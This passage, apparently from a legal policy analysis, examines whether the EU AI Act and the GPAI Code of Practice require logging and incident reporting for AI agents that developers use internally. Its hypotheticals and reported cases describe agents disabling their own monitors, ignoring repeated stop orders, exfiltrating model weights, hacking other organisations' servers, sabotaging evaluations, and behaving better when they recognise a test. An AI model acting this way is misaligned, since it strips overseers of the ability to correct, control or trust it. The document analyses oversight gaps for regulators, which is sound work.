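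Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on a system or model before it is put into service or placed on the market. Pistillo argues that this exemption covers work on the system, not work that staff do with it, and that it ends when internal deployment begins, if that deployment counts as putting the system into service.

It is hard to tell when testing ends. Engineers who use an unfinished agent for their real work and report its faults are both testing and using it, and a developer could describe months of such use as testing. Pistillo leaves open which stages of development the exemption covers. A reasonable criterion would be whether the company relies on the results. If the company puts code written by the agent into its own systems, the agent is in use, even if the company calls this testing.

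### An unreleased model in California

Suppose an American developer has trained a new model but not released it, and only its staff in California use it, through a coding agent. The developer has not put the agent into service in the Union, and no deployer is located there. The Act probably does not apply unless some output reaches the Union.

If the agent writes a research memo and a colleague in Dublin uses it, Article 2(1)(c) could bring the agent within the Act. It would be hard to argue the same if the agent wrote training code for a later model that the company sells in Europe, since many other steps also went into making that model. Article 2(1)(c) also covers only systems, not models. Recital 97 extends the duties to the model only if the developer has put the system into service or made it available on the market, and under Article 3(11), own use counts as putting a system into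 service only if it is in the Union. A memo sent to Dublin would therefore probably not trigger the model duties.

The guidelines' example of essential internal processes might place a model that runs outside the Union on the Union market. The example requires the people whose rights are affected to be in the Union, but it does not specify where an essential process has to take place. The European Commission could argue that a model running in California is on the Union market if a chatbot sold in Europe depends on it. A developer would reply that the definition still requires supply for use on the Union market, and that an internal tool in California never left the company.

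The answer changes if the developer plans to release the model in Europe. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities, and the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies throughout that lifecycle. It is unclear how this fits with the exemption for development work in Article 2(8), but the Commission clearly expects providers to act before release. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold, which can be before training starts.

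The Commission could therefore know that a model exists while only Californian staff are using it. But the provider only has to show in its notification that the model meets the threshold, mainly by estimating the computing power and explaining how it arrived at the estimate. The Commission would not learn from the notification what the company's agents were doing. A developer that never intended to place the model on the Union market could also argue that it was not a "provider" of that model and so did not have to notify the Commission.

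### The same model in Dublin

If the developer gives the same agent to engineers in Dublin, the case that the Act applies is much stronger. The developer has supplied the agent for its own use in the Union, and its Irish office is probably a deployer. Under Recital 97, the model then counts as placed on the market. Because the model poses systemic risk, the exemption for purely internal processes does not apply, at least according to the Commission's 2024 answers.

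The developer could still argue that Article 3(63) excludes the model if the engineers use it only for AI research. It might also argue that the use takes place in California, where the servers are. Pistillo notes that the meaning of "in the Union" remains unclear. But the users' location seems the more natural test, since otherwise a company could avoid the Act by moving its servers.

The developer could avoid the duties more simply by withdrawing the agent from its Dublin staff. Its California staff could keep using the agent with the same permissions, and the risk of losing control of it would hardly change. A developer based in Paris would not have that option.

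### A released model that staff also use

If the developer already sells the model in Europe, that release has triggered the model duties, whether or not internal use alone would. For a model released there before 2 August 2025, the developer has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission understands a model's lifecycle to include its development, market availability and use. The developer's assessment of systemic risk should therefore cover its own use of the model as well as its customers'.

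This also applies to versions that customers never see. If the developer trains the released model further to make a better research assistant for its own staff, the Commission regards the result as the same model, because it comes from the same large pre-training run. A model from a new run is a different model, and the developer's duties for it would again depend on where staff used it and whether the developer planned to release it. The most capable internal model often comes from a new run, so it can be uncertain whether the Act applies to that model even when it fully applies to the developer's products.

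### What coverage would mean for records

If a court accepted every argument for coverage, the developer in the Dublin case would have all the duties of a model provider, but none of these requires an event log of what the agent does. The Act's rules for systems would also apply to the agent, but they would require a log only if the agent was high-risk.

Once the postponed rules apply, the same developer would have to keep event logs if its Dublin office used the model to rank job applicants. If a coding agent in the same office stopped its own monitor, the developer might have to report the consequences as a serious incident, but the Act would not have required it to record the command the agent used.

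## Does serious incident reporting supply the missing records?

Serious incident reporting supplies only some of the missing records. A provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and if it follows the Code of Practice, it keeps the documentation for five years. But the provider reports what it knows once it notices an incident, and it need not have logged the model's earlier activity. Many signs that people are losing control of a model also involve none of the harms that make an incident reportable.

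### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) requires these providers to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal). They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The provision sets no deadline in days and does not list what a report must contain.

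Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition in Article 3(49) covers AI systems, but Article 55 is about models. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission therefore applies the same list of harms to models. It also adds serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, including cyberattacks and the (self-)exfiltration of the model's parameters. It bases this addition on providers' duties to reduce systemic risk and to secure their models. Without it, a provider would not have to report that a model had copied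 itself out of the company unless one of the listed harms followed.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is the best guide to how the Commission understands the harms, although it deals with high-risk systems and leaves reporting on models to other documents. An incident or malfunction can be as small as a drop in accuracy or unexpected behaviour, so an agent that ignored a stop command would easily qualify. Its consequences, however, must be serious. Damage to property counts if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose, and whether the damage is permanent also matters. A disruption of infrastructure is irreversible if, for example, it destroys essential records that nobody can reliably restore. Breaches of fundamental rights count only if they are significant and large in scale.

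These thresholds exclude most of what is likely to go wrong in internal deployment. If an agent deleted a database of experimental results and engineers restored it overnight from a backup, the developer would probably have no serious incident to report, even if the agent had ignored three instructions to stop.

### From the first report to the archive

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supplies the detail that Article 55 lacks. Under its Commitment 9, a signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It has ten days to report a death, and fifteen to report other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights. The duty also applies if the signatory suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the event. Each period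 runs from the day the signatory becomes aware of the model's involvement.

Providers send their reports through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). Its fields follow the nine items in Measure 9.2 of the Code. Providers can easily supply several of these items without any log of the model's activity.

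| Information required | Due in the initial report? | Can a provider supply it without logs of the model's activity? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates, or best approximations | Yes | Often, from the victim's account |
| 2. The harm and who suffered it | Yes | Usually |
| 3. The chain of events | Yes | Only in part |
| 4. The model involved | Yes | Usually, though perhaps not the exact version |
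| 5. A description of the available material on the model's involvement | Yes | Yes, since it can report that little exists |
| 6. The provider's response | Yes | Yes |
| 7. Recommendations to the authorities | Yes | Yes |
| 8. A root cause analysis, including the model's inputs and outputs | No | Hardly |
| 9. Connected patterns from monitoring, such as near misses | No | Hardly |

A signatory can leave the two items that depend most on logs out of its first report. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, adding information as it becomes available. A final report with all nine items is due within 60 days of resolution. Under the Code, an incident is resolved when the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The Code sets no deadline for resolving an incident,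 so the root cause analysis could arrive many months after the event.

Under the fifth item, the signatory describes the material it has but does not have to attach it. An AI Office official who wanted to read the transcript would have to ask for it separately.

Under Measure 9.4, signatories keep documentation of all relevant information they gathered under the commitment for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. That is ten times the six-month minimum for the logs of high-risk systems. However, "documentation" might mean an investigator's summary of a transcript rather than the transcript itself. Other EU law, such as data protection law, can also require a company to delete some of this documentation sooner.

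### Recording before anything goes wrong

Recital (j) of the Code of Practice contains the best argument for keeping logs in advance. It says signatories need processes to track and document relevant information before a serious incident, because that information may be lost or overwritten before a company notices the incident. The Commission gives the same rationale for reporting, as act legal notes.

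The concern is realistic for agents. The instruction that started a run may be in a chat program, the engineer's approval in another system, and the commands in a log on a temporary computer that the developer's software deletes when the task ends. Nobody has a reason to save all three records until something goes wrong.

The measures under Commitment 9 do not clearly require what the recital recommends. Suppose a developer deletes its agents' transcripts after 30 days unless a monitor has flagged them, and on 1 March one of its agents breaks into another company's server. On 20 June the other company complains, and the developer realises that its agent was involved. It sends an initial report by 25 June and updates by 23 July, 20 August and 17 September. It resolves the incident on 1 October, files the final report by 30 November and keeps its documentation for five years. The developer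 has met every deadline, but it deleted the unflagged transcript on 31 March, more than eleven weeks before the complaint.

The developer would not necessarily breach Measure 9.2 by leaving the inputs and outputs out of its root cause analysis, because signatories must provide the nine items only "to the best of their knowledge". This qualification is reasonable, since a company cannot report what it does not know, but it allows a company with poor logs to file a thinner report than a company with good ones and still comply. Such a company will also discover fewer incidents, and discover them later, which postpones the reporting deadlines.

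The nine items also omit the date the provider noticed the incident. The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate entries for when the incident happened, when the company detected it and when it became aware that it had to report it. A regulator can calculate the delay from those dates and ask about it.

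Measure 9.1, on how signatories find incidents, is of little help with internal use. Signatories consider the Code's methods for post-market monitoring, which by definition begins when a model goes on the market. They also review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and other companies how to report problems. These sources suit a product with millions of customers, but they would hardly ever reveal what an agent had done inside its developer's network unless the damage reached somebody else.

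A regulator could still argue that the commitment indirectly requires logs. Signatories promise "appropriate processes and measures" for keeping track of relevant information throughout the model lifecycle, and the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, through best practice or something better. Under Recital (i), signatories should interpret the Code in light of that purpose. If leading developers already keep transcripts of their agents' work, a company that kept none would find it hard to argue that its processes are appropriate.

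This argument would probably succeed against a developer that recorded nothing, but it is much less useful against one that recorded something, because the Code doesn't specify which events to log, in how much detail, or the minimum time to keep records that the developer has not yet connected to an incident. The developer in the example had a process, and could describe deletion after 30 days as a reasonable balance between safety, cost and its employees' privacy. Article 55(1)(c) doesn't settle the matter either. The phrase "keep track of" suggests continuous work, but the provider must track information about serious incidents, and on 31 March the developer did not know that there had been one.

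### Near misses

Near misses matter more for loss of control than for most other risks, because monitoring for loss of control is meant to catch the problem while people can still correct it. Under the Code of Practice, signatories take near misses into account when they identify systemic risks. A signatory may also have to reassess its safety framework after a near miss that likely indicates that the risks from one of its models are no longer acceptable. A serious incident report can include near misses as part of a pattern connected to that incident.

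None of these provisions requires a signatory to report an incident that was only a near miss. The AI Office might learn of one indirectly, because a signatory that changes its framework has to explain how and why in a changelog and give the Office unredacted access to the new version within five business days. But a signatory that wrote "we have tightened the permissions of internal agents" would meet the changelog requirement without revealing what an agent had done to prompt the change.

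The drafting is also slightly inconsistent. Measure 2.1 refers to information about near misses "pursuant to Commitment 9", as if signatories collected it under that commitment, but Commitment 9 mentions near misses only once, as an example of the patterns in the ninth item.

Other regimes cover potential harm as well as actual harm. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, companies in important sectors must report incidents that could cause severe operational disruption, even if they haven't. The EU's directive on critical entities has a similar rule for events that could significantly disrupt essential services. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm" to people, property or the environment. Under that definition, a regulator could collect reports of an agent's failed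 attempts as well as its successes.

There is a practical reason to report near misses selectively. Anthropic's monitor blocked more than 21,000 decisions by its internal agents in August 2026, and each could be called a near miss under a broad definition. The AI Office would learn little from 21,000 separate reports, most of them presumably about clumsy commands. The European Commission makes a similar point in its draft guidance on high-risk systems, where it treats the seriousness test as a filter against reports that call for no action. This is a good objection to reporting every near miss, but a weaker one to reporting the few that a company's own staff consider alarming, and it does not apply to keeping records of them.

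### An attempt that causes no harm

Suppose an agent tries to copy its model's weights to an outside server, but a firewall stops the transfer. Nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. Whether the developer has to report the attempt depends on how one reads two documents that are hard to reconcile.

The narrow reading begins with Article 3(49) of the Act, which covers an incident that "leads to" one of the listed harms. This one led to none of them. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation, so a signatory could argue that the Code cannot widen the Act's definition. Even under Measure 9.3, the model's involvement must have led to a serious cybersecurity breach. In ordinary language, a breach means a defence failed, and here it held, so on this reading the attempt was a near miss.

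The broad reading relies on other parts of the glossary. The definition of (self-)exfiltration covers "access or transfer", so an agent that opened the weight files arguably meets it even if it sent them nowhere. Under the glossary, "including" also introduces the minimum content of a term. Since Measure 9.3 refers to a serious breach "including" exfiltration and cyberattacks, both would count as serious breaches without a separate test of how serious they were, and a cyberattack would count even if it failed. The Commission's reason for adding this category applies to failed attempts too, because they are evidence about how dangerous the model is and how well the developer has secured it.

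The broad reading is more convincing when the agent reached the weights, because the definition explicitly covers access. The narrow reading fits the text better when the firewall kept the agent from reaching the weights. The table applies both readings to events that cause none of the harms in Article 3(49).

| Event | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sends the weights to an outside server | Reportable under the Code; a provider could dispute this under the Act | Reportable within five days |
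| An agent opens the weight files without permission but sends nothing | Near miss | Reportable within five days |
| A firewall blocks an agent before it reaches the weights | Near miss | Possibly reportable as a cyberattack |
| An agent switches off its own monitor for two hours | Not reportable | Possibly reportable as a cybersecurity breach |
| An agent keeps doing harmless work after repeated orders to stop | Not reportable | Probably not reportable |

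Whether stopping a monitor counts as a serious incident depends on what a cybersecurity breach is, which Commitment 9 does not define. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. An agent that stopped a monitor would have compromised the availability of a service on its developer's network. This is only an analogy, because the Commission notes in the draft guidance that definitions from other laws do not apply to the AI Act. The breach would also have to be serious.

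No reading easily covers the last event, because the agent has not taken or attacked anything. Yet of the five events, it is the closest to the Code's definition of loss of control.

It is also uncertain whether the category covers attacks by a model on other parties' computers. The European Commission refers to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" and connects them with the provider's duty to protect the model, which suggests attacks on the provider. Measure 9.3 applies when the involvement of a signatory's model led to the breach, and that wording fits an attack by the model at least as well. Including attacks by the model is the preferable interpretation, since it would be strange if a provider had to report the theft of its model but not the model breaking into another party's computers.

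### What Article 73 adds for high-risk systems

Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents under Article 73 to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident happened. The deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days are the same as in the Code. Article 73 has no category for cybersecurity breaches, so the rules for models are stricter in that respect.

Article 73 protects evidence better than Commitment 9 once an incident is known. A provider must inform the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's draft guidance lists such changes, including modifying log files, disabling monitoring tools and making it harder to reconstruct the sequence of events. Commitment 9 has no comparable rule. After an incident with an internal agent, a developer would understandably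 want to change the agent's permissions and retrain the model at once, and the commitment does not require it to preserve the original state first.

The larger difference is that high-risk systems will have to keep event logs under Article 12, while the general-purpose models covered by the reporting duty have no equivalent logging requirement. When the provider of a high-risk system discovers an incident, there should therefore be logs to protect.

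As far as is publicly known, the guidance on Article 73 is still a draft. The European Commission released it for comment on 26 September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by October. Finishing the guidance may be less urgent now that the EU has postponed the main high-risk rules.

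### The reports filed so far

The Commission has publicly confirmed at least one incident report about a general-purpose model. In early September 2026 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received a report from OpenAI and was examining it, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The report concerned the activity of OpenAI's agents on DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers. Regnier declined to say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met the deadline. The report is not public. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI may not have been required to file it.

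OpenAI filed no formal report for another incident, known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*), adding that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before the reporting duty applies.

Companies also inform the Commission without necessarily filing a report. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests, Commission officials said at the end of July that both companies had told them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Such a briefing may be quicker and franker than a report, but it need not contain the nine items, and it is unclear whether the five-year retention period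 would cover the material it was based on.

Lawyers disagree about whether those incidents were reportable. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. Others doubt that the Act covers tests of a model before its release, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which relays reporting by Euronews. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model escaped from its test environment and this affected the EU market. On that view, a developer would not have to report an agent that misbehaved in a test but never escaped.

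## What else must developers document, and what can the Commission demand?

Developers that follow the Code of Practice have to describe their models at length and keep some of those descriptions for ten years. But the Code requires very few records of what a model did, and most of its documentation duties begin only when the model goes on the market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers and access to their models, but it cannot use these powers to obtain logs that a developer never made or has already deleted.

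### Monitoring a model after its release

Measure 3.5 of the Code covers post-market monitoring, which runs from the day a signatory places a model on the market until it withdraws the model. It is meant to check whether the model's risks are still acceptable. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) gives eleven examples of suitable methods, including "privacy-preserving logging" of the model's inputs and outputs and monitoring what outsiders cannot see, such as hidden chains of thought.

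A signatory that used both methods on its internal agents would have much of what an investigator needs. However, signatories only have to take the examples into account, so one could decide that user feedback and bug bounties (payments to people who find faults) were enough.

Another, binding part of the measure helps more with internal use. A signatory that provides or deploys systems containing its own model must monitor the model as part of those systems. A developer that sells a model and also runs coding agents on it therefore cannot limit its monitoring to customers' use. The duty probably also covers versions that only staff use, because the Code's glossary generally treats a model's most advanced versions, and those with the fewest safeguards, as part of the same model. The measure does not say what form monitoring must take, so a weekly count of blocked commands would qualify, even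 though nobody could reconstruct a single run from it.

Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, its chains of thought and the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed. The evaluators can run their own tests, but they do not get access to more capable versions that the developer keeps for its staff, or to records of the model's earlier work.

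### The Model Report

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report and gives the AI Office access to it, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. Under Measure 7.1, the report describes the model's past and expected uses, including any work on developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Because past uses count, the report should mention the months in which staff used the model before its release. But a sentence such as "our engineers use the model to write and review training code" might be enough. The measure doesn't require the signatory to report the number of agents, their permissions or the share of work they do.

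The AI Office may also receive this description late. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can deliver the full report up to 15 business days after release and send an interim report in the meantime. The interim report explains why the signatory considers the risks acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the description of the model's use.

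Measure 7.3 is the only measure that routinely gives the AI Office parts of transcripts. The report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation. These samples can be whole trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent's attempt at a task. The report must also contain any trajectory that materially informs the understanding of a risk.

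Five random samples will probably miss a rare problem that the developer has overlooked. Suppose a developer runs a test 1,000 times and the model quietly sabotages the task in ten of the runs. The chance that five random runs include at least one of the ten is about 5% (1 − 0.99^5). The AI Office would need nearly 70 runs for an even chance. It can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, which gives developers a good reason to keep their evaluation transcripts, but the Code doesn't specify how long to keep them. All of these samples come from tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does in real work.

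Signatories must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that events have materially undermined their case for the model's safety. Measure 7.6 lists near misses, new tools and material changes in how people use the model as examples. The AI Office could therefore learn of a near miss inside the company through an updated report, even if the developer did not have to report it as a serious incident. A developer that gave its internal agents much wider permissions might have to update the report too. The developer must finish the update before a deliberate change to the model reaches the market. If the change stays inside the company, the developer only has to finish the update within a reasonable time.

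Developers also need to update their reports on the most capable models on the market every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is due in less than a month, or the model is no riskier than one already assessed. This rule does not cover a company's most capable internal model until the company releases it.

### Ten years of descriptions

Under Measure 10.1, signatories draw up and update detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations and the safety mitigations. They give these to the AI Office on request and keep them for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. An official in 2035 could therefore find out that a model released in 2026 ran inside a coding agent and which program was meant to monitor it, but not whether that program was running at a particular time.

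Signatories also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation so that they can show the AI Office that they followed the Code. They need not store this information in one place and can wait to compile it until the AI Office asks. That saves paperwork, but an account reconstructed from old emails three years later is weaker evidence than a dated record made at the time.

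### Security records

The security measures in Appendix 4 come closest to requiring event logs for unreleased models. Signatories keep a secure registry of all devices and locations that store the model's parameters (weights), and set up alerts for copying to devices they do not manage. They also use intrusion detection or similar tools on all networks and devices, and have a security team follow up the alerts. The Code counts AI models among possible insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies, so these measures should be designed with a company's own agents in mind.

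Such tools typically record which programs start on a computer, which files they open and which connections they make. If an agent stopped a monitor for two hours in March, the tool would probably show which account did it and when. It would not normally record the agent's instructions or written reasoning, so it might not show why the agent did it. It also may not raise an alert when a coding agent misuses permissions it legitimately holds.

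Signatories can replace any measure listed in the appendix with another that achieves the same objective, and can introduce the measures in stages as the model becomes more capable. The appendix sets no period for keeping alerts or old versions of the registry. The AI Office receives a description of the security measures in the Model Report, but not the data those measures generate.

### Models that never reach the market

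| Record | When the duty begins | How long the signatory keeps it | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of post-market monitoring (Measure 3.5) | Market placement | No period set | What the Model Report includes |
| Model Report (Measures 7.1 to 7.7) | Market placement | No period set | The report and its updates |
| Samples from evaluations (Measure 7.3) | Market placement | No period set | At least five per relevant evaluation, more on request |
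| Detailed descriptions (Measure 10.1) | No date set | Ten years from market placement | The descriptions, on request |
| Registry of stored weights (Appendix 4.2) | While the weights are unreleased | No period set | A description of the measure |
| Intrusion detection data (Appendix 4.5) | During the model's whole life, possibly in stages | No period set | A description of the measure |

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, runs agents on it until December, and then retires it and sells a successor. The retired model never needed a Model Report, and its ten-year period never started. The successor's report must explain how the developer built the successor, and it may mention the earlier model, but it need not describe anything that went wrong with the agents that did the building.

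Other measures apply throughout a model's life, including before release. Under Measure 1.2, signatories carry out lighter evaluations at set points, for example when training reaches a certain amount of computing power or when more people gain access. Under Measure 4.2, they proceed with the "development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" of a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The glossary defines use as "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors". A signatory must therefore decide whether its own internal use is acceptably safe, and the AI Office can ask for evidence of that decision while the use continues. This assumes that the Act covers the model before release, which is disputed.

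A developer would struggle to make this decision well without records. When it prepares a model for release, Appendix 3.3 requires it to consider how far anyone or anything has "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" its safeguards. After months of internal use, it could hardly do so without logs from those months. This is probably the best argument that the Code implicitly requires logging of internal agents. Its weakness is that Appendix 3 governs the full assessment before release, and Measure 1.2 expressly exempts the lighter evaluations from Appendix 3. A developer that never plans to release the model may never face the question.

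### Who has signed

The European Commission's official page for the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI has signed the Safety and Security chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta had announced before the first signatures that it would not sign. Some smaller companies on the list may not have signed the Safety and Security chapter, because it is optional for providers that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk.

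In September 2026 the page still had the July 2025 text. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could agree on what signatories should record when they monitor internal agents, without redrafting the Code.

A provider that does not sign must demonstrate compliance "through other means", according to the European Commission. It still has the duties in the Act, but it has not promised to supply five samples per evaluation, maintain a registry of weights or keep descriptions for ten years. The AI Office may therefore have to ask it for information that signatories send without being asked.

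According to the recitals of the 2026 amending law, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, codes of practice have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. The AI Office can therefore find that a signatory followed the Code but still breached the Act, although the Office would presumably be reluctant to do so.

### The Commission's powers

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to produce documentation and any additional information needed to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, according to Mondaq.

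If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, according to SpringLex's copy of the provision, *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and this may include every level of access that the provider's employees have. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

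This access is wide, but an evaluation mainly shows what a model does now. If officials gave the model the same task a hundred times and it stopped its monitor in eight runs, they would learn something important about its tendencies. They still would not know whether an agent had stopped the monitor in March, particularly if the developer had retrained the model since then. Employee-level access might let them open any logs the company still had, if the evaluation required them. The Commission may also require the provider to disable logging of the Commission's access to keep the evaluation confidential, since the developer could otherwise learn the test questions. As a result, the company's records of that period may be incomplete.

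Article 93 lets the Commission require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability. If a provider offers commitments, the Commission can also make them legally binding. Article 101 provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties, ignoring a request, answering one misleadingly or obstructing an evaluation.

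The AI Office can inspect premises and interview people only when supervising AI systems, not models. It now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model, so it might be able to inspect a developer's premises over an internal coding agent. But the inspection would have to concern a duty that applies to that agent, and the logging duty usually does not.

### Can a request produce a log that nobody kept?

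The Commission cannot obtain records that no longer exist, and the Act does not require model providers to preserve records in case the Commission asks for them. The implementing regulation covers access, experts, hearings, confidential documents and time limits, but contains no duty to preserve records, even after the Commission has opened proceedings. A provider that deleted transcripts after receiving a request for them would risk a fine for an incomplete answer, but if it had deleted them a week earlier under its normal policy, it could truthfully answer that it no longer had them.

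The Commission has five years to fine a provider for an infringement, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years. It could therefore open a case in 2030 over an infringement in 2026. A developer that deletes transcripts after 30 days would have destroyed the relevant ones years earlier.

The Commission can order online platforms to preserve records under another law, the Digital Services Act. In January 2026 it ordered the social media platform X to keep all internal documents and data about its chatbot Grok until the end of 2026, according to CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok*. The Commission had not yet opened an investigation when it issued the order, as The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* notes. An official worried about an AI agent that a developer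 uses internally would want this kind of order, but the rules for general-purpose models do not expressly provide for one.

The Commission might be able to order a developer to preserve transcripts as an interim measure. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation allows interim measures before proceedings begin. Its example is keeping a model off the market, which leaves room for milder measures. However, the case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage, and the Commission must already see a prima facie infringement. Officials who only suspect that relevant transcripts are about to be deleted would rarely have enough evidence for that.

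The Commission can still use its existing powers to improve future records. Under Article 91, it could ask a developer which internal agents it logs, in how much detail, who can alter the logs and when it deletes them. The developer would have to answer truthfully, and a poor answer could count against it when the AI Office judges whether it assesses loss-of-control risk properly. The Commission could then accept a binding commitment under Article 93 to log internal agents and keep the logs for, say, two years, which would produce useful evidence from then on. But this depends on the AI Office asking early, and on the lack of logs casting doubt on whether the developer is meeting an existing duty.

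The Commission also has limited staff for this work. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that about 40 officials worked on AI safety. They could read only a tiny part of what one large developer's agents produce, so they need to know which records to ask for.

### The first binding requests

The Commission used Article 91 for the first time in late August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August. It reports that those sent to more than 30 companies concerned copyright and summaries of training data, and that a separate set on safety and security went to developers of some of the most advanced models.

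Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises Euractiv's report on the safety questions. The Commission asked how developers protect their models and infrastructure, including against theft by other AI systems. It also asked what access they give external evaluators, how they follow up the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after public release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said it had not asked every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some.

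The question about theft by AI systems is the most relevant to internal use. To answer it fully, a developer would probably have to explain how it would detect an agent trying to steal the weights, and therefore what it records about access to them. The question about monitoring, as reported, covers only the period after public release, not the months of internal use before it. The Commission has not published the requests, and they may go further than these summaries suggest.

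In October Virkkunen said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies that she did not identify, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Two days later, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies. The Commission had not announced any infringement or fine. Virkkunen argued that the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control, and that the Act's rules cover a model's whole lifecycle. That is true of the duty to assess and reduce risk, but the Code shows that the documentation duties largely don't extend across the whole lifecycle.

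### What whistleblowers can add

An employee can tell the AI Office what to ask for. Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the Act, and the AI Office has opened a secure reporting tool for people who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission promises to treat these reports confidentially.

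Reports from employees could greatly help the AI Office obtain records before a company deletes them. An engineer may know that an agent disabled a monitor, which server holds the transcript and when the company will delete it. If the company keeps transcripts for 30 days and she reports the incident on day 10, the AI Office has 20 days to request that specific transcript. Without her report, it would probably not know the transcript existed. Her account would also be evidence, including of events the company never logged, although it could not replace a record of the exact commands.

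The channel's main limit is that it is for possible violations of the Act. An engineer who reports that her employer keeps no logs of its internal coding agents may not be describing a violation, because no provision clearly requires those logs. A report that the company had concealed a serious incident or misled the AI Office would be more likely to describe one. The Code is broader. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true, whether or not the Act has been broken. But these are examples, and only signatories have agreed to them.

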